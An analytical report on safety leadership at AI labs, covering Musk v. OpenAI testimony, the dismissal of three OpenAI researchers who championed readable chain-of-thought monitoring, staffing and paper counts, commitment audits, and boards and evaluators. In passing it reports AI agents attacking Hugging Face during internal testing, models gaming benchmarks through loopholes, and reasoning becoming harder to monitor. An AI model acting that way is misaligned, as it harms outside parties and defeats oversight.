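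Campbell's most specific example was that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. She said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and know that people were reliably following its safety processes, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

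OpenAI's lawyers won two concessions from Campbell. She agreed that developing commercial AI products required a lot of compute, although she said this was not necessarily needed for the mission. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The second concession weakened Musk's claim to be the better guardian of safety, but it did not show that OpenAI's approach was adequate.

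The India deployment is the strongest part of her testimony, because it was a single event that records could confirm and she did not exaggerate its importance. Her account of a change in culture is an impression, but she did not form it for the trial. She had already told colleagues in her 2024 resignation message that some of the past year's shifts had unsettled her. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* gives Brundage's departure and the end of their team as the immediate reason for her exit. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) had reported Superalignment's closure at the time, so the confusion over when it closed shows the need to check dates in accounts of testimony against older records.

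Murati made a more serious claim in a recorded deposition, saying Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati can establish what Altman said to her, but not whether he lied or had misunderstood the lawyers. The lawyers could confirm whether they had cleared the model.

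OpenAI's former technology chief runs a competitor, but not all of her testimony helped the case against Altman. She had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Other witnesses had closer ties to Musk. Shivon Zilis, a former board member who works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without notifying it.

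Expert testimony needs a different kind of caution because experts may be asked to assume the facts on which they give opinions. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour for his opinion on how non-profits should behave. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that these events took place.

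On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the defence had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plan for a for-profit company, and that he sued after the legal deadline. A verdict that a claim came too late does not decide whether OpenAI's safety culture got worse, whether the India deployment broke its rules or whether Altman misled Murati, nor does it mean that the jurors disbelieved Campbell. Musk said he would appeal.

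### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Korbak and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wanted people to remain able to read how AI models reason. Since late 2024, many models have written out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can search these steps for signs that a model is planning something it should not. OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

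The method works only as long as models write their reasoning down. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the calculations it performs before each one are hard for people to interpret. If engineers let it calculate for longer before each token, it may solve harder problems with fewer written steps, so people see less of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently made a change of this kind. The Information reported on 1 September that the Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". He also worried publicly about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

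The three had been working on the problem for more than a year. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on why companies should preserve readable reasoning. Wang and leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni shared a link with an internal group that included Pachocki.

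By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that the company authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets first. This account comes from Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Hindustan Times in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The proposal was skilful issue selling because an agreement covering every company would have spared OpenAI from giving up an advantage alone.

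Within weeks of the story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. Some of them had sent him disappearing messages on the Signal app. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

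The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing. Korbak was told that he had communicated in the wrong way with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

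OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

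The choice of people proves little about OpenAI's motive. An honest search for someone who had leaked model designs would have begun with staff who discussed those designs with outsiders, as the safety researchers were doing. A company that wanted to punish its critics would have picked the same people. Or the three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

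OpenAI's best argument is that it had tolerated these critics for months. It let Korbak complain in public and then named him to the team that worked with METR. But it has not said what the extra breach of trust was. It may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would also deny it. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, since they might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the charge. OpenAI faced a similar dispute after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner claims he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

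On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety evaluators, preserve readable reasoning and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed the industry needed a shared commitment to keep models monitorable. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

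OpenAI therefore kept the principle after dismissing three of its main champions, but it is not yet a commitment that outsiders can check. The leaders' statement mentions OpenAI's published tests of how easily people can monitor a model, but sets no minimum score for future models. A rule against selling models that score below a set minimum would put OpenAI's revenue at risk and show whether the company had changed course.

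The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators. It had not done so by later in October, when it said it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood Research, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The effect on employees may be more serious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had acted fairly, because its staff still do not know exactly what the three did wrong.

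### Whether leaving changed anything

Staff can press for a slowdown without resigning. In July 2026, people at several leading AI companies signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang later wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier laboratory staff. If her guess was right, about nine in ten had not signed, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed and how many were worried about their jobs.

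Coxon's resignation came two months later and reached far more people. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns the next day and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

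Both companies were already moving in this direction, so Coxon's resignation may have changed their policies less than the timing suggests. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published his essay, since more than 100 million views are hard for a chief executive to ignore, but Amodei may also have begun writing it before the resignation. French-Owen had written that public sentiment strongly influenced OpenAI's products, and the same could be true of its statements on safety. Dated drafts and messages between the executives would help to show how much influence Coxon had.

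The Hugging Face attack could explain both events. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American laboratories more practical. He also told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on it had been "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, days before he quit. This is one of the few links that a participant has confirmed. The report depended partly on people who were still working inside the system. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it. Some of the influence that seems to come from Coxon's exit may therefore have come from a champion who stayed.

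A laboratory also gives up much less by making an endorsement than by accepting a delay. Anthropic did postpone its next training run in November, but Amodei called this a precaution, and 11 weeks of other events separate it from Coxon's post. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September followed a new containment failure, which is enough to explain it.

Leaving probably made more sense for Coxon than it would for a head of safety. After four months at Anthropic he had no team to protect and little say in its decisions, so he gained a very large audience and gave up almost no influence inside the company. Robinson gave up more, because he knew the launch process well and could shape what OpenAI told the public about each model. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he admitted in his essay that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché". If he is right, each new one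 will attract less attention, but the company will still lose someone who knew how its safety work was done.

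## Counts of staff and research, and audits of company promises

Resignation statements and testimony each give one person's view. If companies do less safety work after losing a champion, some of the change should also be measurable in how many safety staff remain, what share of a company's research concerns safety, and how many promises it keeps. The available counts partly agree with the case histories, but few cover a company both before and after a departure.

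### Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo quit as a governance researcher at OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there were left. By his estimates, OpenAI had lost about 47% of its AGI safety staff in 2024.

Goldman's article does not explain how Kokotajlo counted, and he had left the company four months earlier. It does name ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. If Kokotajlo counted all ten and himself, they make up 11 of the 14 departures, so his estimate is believable.

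His definition of AGI safety was probably narrow. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 members when it closed in May, so a total of 30 could have included few of the people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. He also counted departures but not replacements. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers that summer, he could still have said that nearly half had left, although the total would have fallen by only four. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

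It would also help to know what share of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same months. A loss of 47% is striking if 10% of the others left, and much less so if 40% did.

Goldman received OpenAI's reply a day after the article appeared. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another.

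The estimate fits the case histories, in which resignations continued after Sutskever and Leike left. Kokotajlo did not think anyone had coordinated the departures, and described people as "individually giving up". They may have been reacting to the same conditions as their leaders, in which case they might have left even if Leike had stayed.

### Later headcounts and moves between laboratories

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, surveyed nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who work on the safety of its current products.

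OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, including Preparedness, and named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders. By the end of July, Heidecke had left and OpenAI had reportedly split up Preparedness, so the list was out of date within weeks of publication. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their size.

Total staff numbers are easier to find. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A safety team that tripled in size over that period would have lost almost half its share of the staff. Readers would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether safety had become a higher priority, depending on whether they saw only the team's headcount or only its share.

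Moves between laboratories complicate the count further, because safety staff who leave one company may join another. Schulman and Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Three well-known people are too few to show which laboratory is gaining safety staff overall. For that, researchers would need each person's employer and type of work in every year. They could find most of the employers in online job profiles, but the type of work is harder to find. Coxon, for example, trained models at Anthropic and was never on a safety team there.

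### Safety papers

Published research is easier to count than staff. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there.

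Of these papers, 31 were about improving how people's feedback shapes a model, and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Ten were about making models behave reliably in unusual situations, and nine were about testing for dangers. None were about controlling a model that its developers do not trust.

Delaney and colleagues then asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. The largest category was also one of the most profitable, since training on human feedback makes chatbots more useful. They acknowledged that the values of staff or leaders might lead a company to do more safety research than its interests required, but left this out because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of topics.

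Champions' influence should be easiest to see in research with little commercial value. One example is the study of "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The Superalignment team planned to train such models. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper of this kind across all three companies, and they did not expect the companies' incentives to do this research to grow much.

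A newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers January 2020 to March 2025. It classifies 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 14% of academic papers. The corporate research was mostly about alignment and testing. Very little dealt with the safety of AI agents, and the following year OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The total of 255 can't be compared directly with the earlier count, which was about a third as large, because the newer study covers a longer period and more companies, and defines safety research more broadly.

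### Unpublished and hard-to-classify research

A company can do a lot of safety research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that publication might help attackers, rivals or foreign governments, and that researchers may not want to take the trouble to write a paper. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he is right, OpenAI could have published fewer papers even if the research had continued.

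The format in which labs share research can also change. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was sharing more of its unfinished safety research, partly through a blog it had started in December. A count of papers would miss the blog posts, and might fall if researchers wrote them instead of papers.

Classification is just as difficult. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes models more capable, and they put each paper in the category that fitted it best. Papers on models that flatter or persuade users were hard to classify and ended up under alignment and other headings, so *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also lists them separately.

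*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) selected its AI safety papers partly by organisation, using a list that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google Research. This is a convenient way to find papers, but a count of them would be a poor measure of a company's commitment to safety, because it could include research on other subjects.

Even a careful count can contain ordinary mistakes. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their study after errors in their code left out relevant papers.

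### A before-and-after calculation

Someone might use such counts to measure the effect of a departure. In an invented example, a safety champion leaves Laboratory A at the end of a year, while nobody comparable leaves Laboratory B.

| | Safety papers in the year before | Safety papers in the year after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A** | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | −10 points |
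| **Laboratory B** | 25 of 100 (25%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | −4 points |

Safety's share of papers fell by four percentage points at B, which is a rough guide to how much it would have fallen at A without the departure. It fell by ten points at A, so the departure seems to have reduced A's share by six points, or about seven papers.

Publication delay makes this estimate much less convincing. Suppose each paper takes nine months from start to publication, and A publishes ten a month. Then 90 of the 120 papers in the second year began before the champion left. If 18 of those 90 were about safety, the share had already fallen to 20% among papers begun while the champion was still there. The departure cannot have reduced the number of safety papers started before it, although it may have led researchers to abandon some unfinished ones. A better comparison would use only papers begun after the departure,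 so the count would start nine months after it.

The estimate is also sensitive to a few classification decisions. If a second reader counted six more of A's second-year papers, all borderline, as safety research, A's share that year would be 25%. The share would then have fallen by five points instead of ten, and the estimated effect would shrink from six points to one.

Rival laboratories are difficult to use as comparisons because they hire each other's staff. Suppose some of A's safety researchers moved to B and wrote three of its 21 safety papers, in place of papers on other subjects. Without those hires, the safety share of B's papers would have fallen by seven points, and the estimated effect at A would be only three points. The first calculation counted the same researchers twice, as a loss to A and a gain to B.

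Finally, this is a single case, and the shares vary from year to year. If the same subtraction gave +5, −7, +2, −1 and +6 points in five earlier years when no champion left either laboratory, a result of −6 would not be unusual. Studies using unexpected deaths can average over hundreds of cases to cancel out much of this random variation, which is impossible with two laboratories and one departure.

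### Scores for the White House commitments

Audits check more directly whether companies keep their promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, scored using only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest, many of them disputed because the commitments were vague.

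OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Nine others scored between 36.7% and 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

The indicator most relevant to champions was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed this indicator but passed the one for advancing AI safety research, even though it closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. A yes-or-no score also cannot show whether a research programme has shrunk.

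Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and a later passage gives it as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores reported for individual companies. Eleven companies scored zero, though some may have had good security they did not want to describe. Conversely, many companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they had no models that produced either.

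The audit did not score the companies before they signed, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed their behaviour. A company could have earned most of its points for things it was already doing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, relies more on expert judgement. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

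| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83.3% | C+ | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | 76.7% (Google) | C | C |
| **Meta** | 66.7% | D | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | Did not sign | D | D- |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | Did not sign | D | F |
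| **Mistral** | Did not sign | Not graded | F |

Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D.

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ even though in February the company had withdrawn its main commitment to pause. The institute criticised the withdrawal and urged Anthropic to reverse it, but the overall grade covers so many other things that a company can drop an important promise without being marked down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the weaker pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. That list is more useful than the grades for studying whether commitments last.

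OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may partly reflect changes in the assessment, rather than only harm from losing safety leaders. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, and one of the seven experts was new.

### What good disclosure can hide

The institute admits that it must assume companies' official reports are true, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It also cannot always tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A few indicators measure other things, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

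OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company had told the institute that it monitored all standard internal use of its coding agents. That statement may well have been true, but it did not cover some training and test runs in which models used tools, so it gave no warning about those runs.

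Testing the models themselves avoids some of this problem. The start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker of how AI agents behave on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8% of cases, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%.

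A simple theory about champions would predict the opposite ranking, since OpenAI has lost most of its early safety leaders while two of DeepMind's founders are still there. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to trick with malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, so the ranking depends on the model and the danger. Customers also dislike models that cheat at their tasks, so any company has a reason to fix that problem even without a champion. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although the start-up says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

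### The data a real test would need

The most useful figure would be the share of compute that each laboratory gives to safety, reported every quarter under a fixed definition. Researchers could then see whether the share fell before or after a champion resigned. They would also need to know how much compute safety teams had asked for, since a team might use less because it had finished a large project.

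Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing gives more detail about compute than private companies usually do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. About $2.4 billion went to serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, which includes any safety research. Anthropic does not explain how it divides compute between training, research and customers, so a promise like OpenAI's 20% would be as hard for outsiders to check at Anthropic as it was at OpenAI.

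AI companies may be disclosing less more generally. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score them on how much they reveal about their main models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Companies revealed less about compute, among other subjects. But the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall in the average exaggerates any change at a typical company.

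To count staff, each laboratory would have to publish every year how many people work mainly on safety and how many joined, left or moved to other work inside the company. Reassignments need a separate column, or the record would not show moves like those of Mądry and Achiam. Anthropic's total headcount and the lists of teams in the Safety Index are much less detailed than this.

Companies do announce some delays. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. OpenAI has publicly explained several pauses. But a company chooses which delays to describe as safety decisions, and it may have other reasons for missing a date. A proper record would give the planned and actual dates of every major launch, the reason for any change, and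 who asked for it.

The number of overruled objections is probably the hardest count to get. Under OpenAI's framework, employees can ask what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, but outsiders have no similar right. The count would also be misleading without the number of objections staff raised. A laboratory might have no overruled objections in a given year because its leaders are excellent or because its staff have stopped objecting.

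## Boards, laws and outside evaluators as substitutes for individual champions

Directors, regulators and invited evaluators can sometimes find out how often a laboratory's leaders overrule its safety staff, while other outsiders cannot. Their roles also continue when the people in them leave, so they might preserve a commitment after its champion has gone. Whether they do depends on who can act, what they know, and what they can do to a company that breaks its commitments. OpenAI's board had an unusually strong sanction because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

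### The memo and the vote

OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors' returns. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. Three of the six directors (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) worked at the company. The others, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent. If Sutskever joined them, they would have the four votes they needed.

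In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for evidence and that he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

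Much of the memo depended on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who Sutskever said had supplied most or all of its screenshots. She was also his source for a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. According to the memo, she had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever believed her and did not check with Lightcap. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

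A memo that relies so heavily on one colleague is a weak basis for dismissing a chief executive, particularly if that colleague might not support the decision in public. The allegations may still have been true, and Sutskever would have found it hard to check them without alerting people who might tell Altman.

### A dispute about honesty that touched on safety

The parts of the memo that lawyers discussed in the deposition are mostly about honesty and management. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, OpenAI described this board as a joint body with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability level. The complaint involved a safety procedure, but the alleged offence was dishonesty. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it, and said he did not know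 whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through the safety board.

OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm's review had found a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and that the board had not dismissed him out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the deposition evidence is consistent with it. The dismissal is therefore a poor example of a champion trying to enforce a particular safety commitment.

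Honesty still mattered to safety, because directors learn about a company's safety work largely from its managers. If they can't trust the chief executive, they can't be sure the company is following its own procedures. Sutskever also had a longer-term worry. Farrow and Marantz (2026) report in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* that as he became convinced OpenAI was close to building AI that could rival people, he told another director he did not think Altman should have "his finger on the button".

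### Why the board's authority failed

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to take them, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever also signed the letter, said he regretted his part in the board's actions, and voted to reinstate Altman, so the board lost the champion who had supplied its evidence.

OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. OpenAI depended on its researchers and on Microsoft's computers, and if both went to Altman, the non-profit would control very little. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that deal was unlikely to go ahead without him.

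Secrecy made it harder for the board to win over the staff. Its public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no examples, so employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to examine the accusation against him. Even Murati wanted Altman to remain. Altman organised his supporters from his house in what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to an article by Farrow and Marantz quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

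The directors also disagreed about what their power was for. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, but he thought it definitely was not. Her position follows from the non-profit's legal purpose, since a charity set up to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But it gave employees no reason to support the board. The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and Reuters reports that Sutskever was "not excited" about it.

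Sutskever blamed a rushed process and the board's inexperience. A better prepared board might have lined up a successor, spoken to Microsoft first and had evidence it could publish. Such evidence would have helped, but some of this preparation would have been hard to do without alerting Altman. Preparation also might not have been enough, because the employees would still have had a lot of money at stake.

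### OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay a model's release until the model meets safety criteria, the Dutch site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Delaying a release is a more practical sanction than dismissing the chief executive, because staff are much less likely to quit over a late model than over the loss of their leader.

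The committee gained legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the change, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that they obtained. The company's directors must put the charitable mission before shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has approval rights over those decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the original plan, so its view that the result was a "substantial improvement" carries some weight.

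The committee is less separate from the company than this suggests. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had one year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors can serve on both boards. Delaware Public Media (2025) described the condition as adding two independent members to the committee itself, a stronger requirement than the official wording.

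No public record shows that the committee has stopped a model. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited concerns from its researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The committee may have been involved, managers may have acted knowing that it could overrule them, or it may have played no part.

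Power over releases also cannot prevent harm that occurs during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a decision to block the public launch would have come too late. The Foundation's approval rights extend beyond releases, but its directors can use them only if someone tells them before a test begins that it is dangerous.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

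Anthropic has tried to solve the same problem by changing who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, has up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, starting with one and rising over time to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor investors can simply fill the Trust with allies. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the company.

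The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These are ordinary choices for a technology company and are little evidence of how the directors would vote in a dispute over safety. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed the founders.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
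|---|---|---|
| **Who can act** | A few of the company's or Foundation's directors | Trustees with no financial stake |
| **Main information** | Reports from OpenAI's staff and managers | Notices and reports from Anthropic |
| **Sanction** | Delay or halt a release | Elect or remove directors |
| **Publicly recorded use** | None | Appointments |

The committee can act faster because it can affect a launch without first changing the board. The Trust is more independent, but its main power is indirect. The directors it appoints would have to outvote the others and might end up removing a founder, which is roughly what OpenAI's board attempted. Anthropic's employees are also loyal to their founders and own valuable shares. The Trust's independence is also limited legally, because a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent.

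The Trust existed when Anthropic withdrew its main commitment to pause in February 2026. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trustees. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as Holden Karnofsky did, or objected without success. A body created to protect a company's mission may not protect every promise the company makes, because its members may decide that a promise no longer serves the mission.

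### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Directors and trustees mainly see what managers show them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, could give them and the public another source of information. Earlier outside assessments were usually narrower. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited access to a model, little background information and little time. METR, however, received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report.

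On 15 October 2026, Anthropic went much further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. The company may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

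According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it is confidential. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. But Hindustan Times reports that staff should not discuss model architectures, which affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read. METR may therefore have trouble investigating the danger that worried Korbak and his colleagues at OpenAI.

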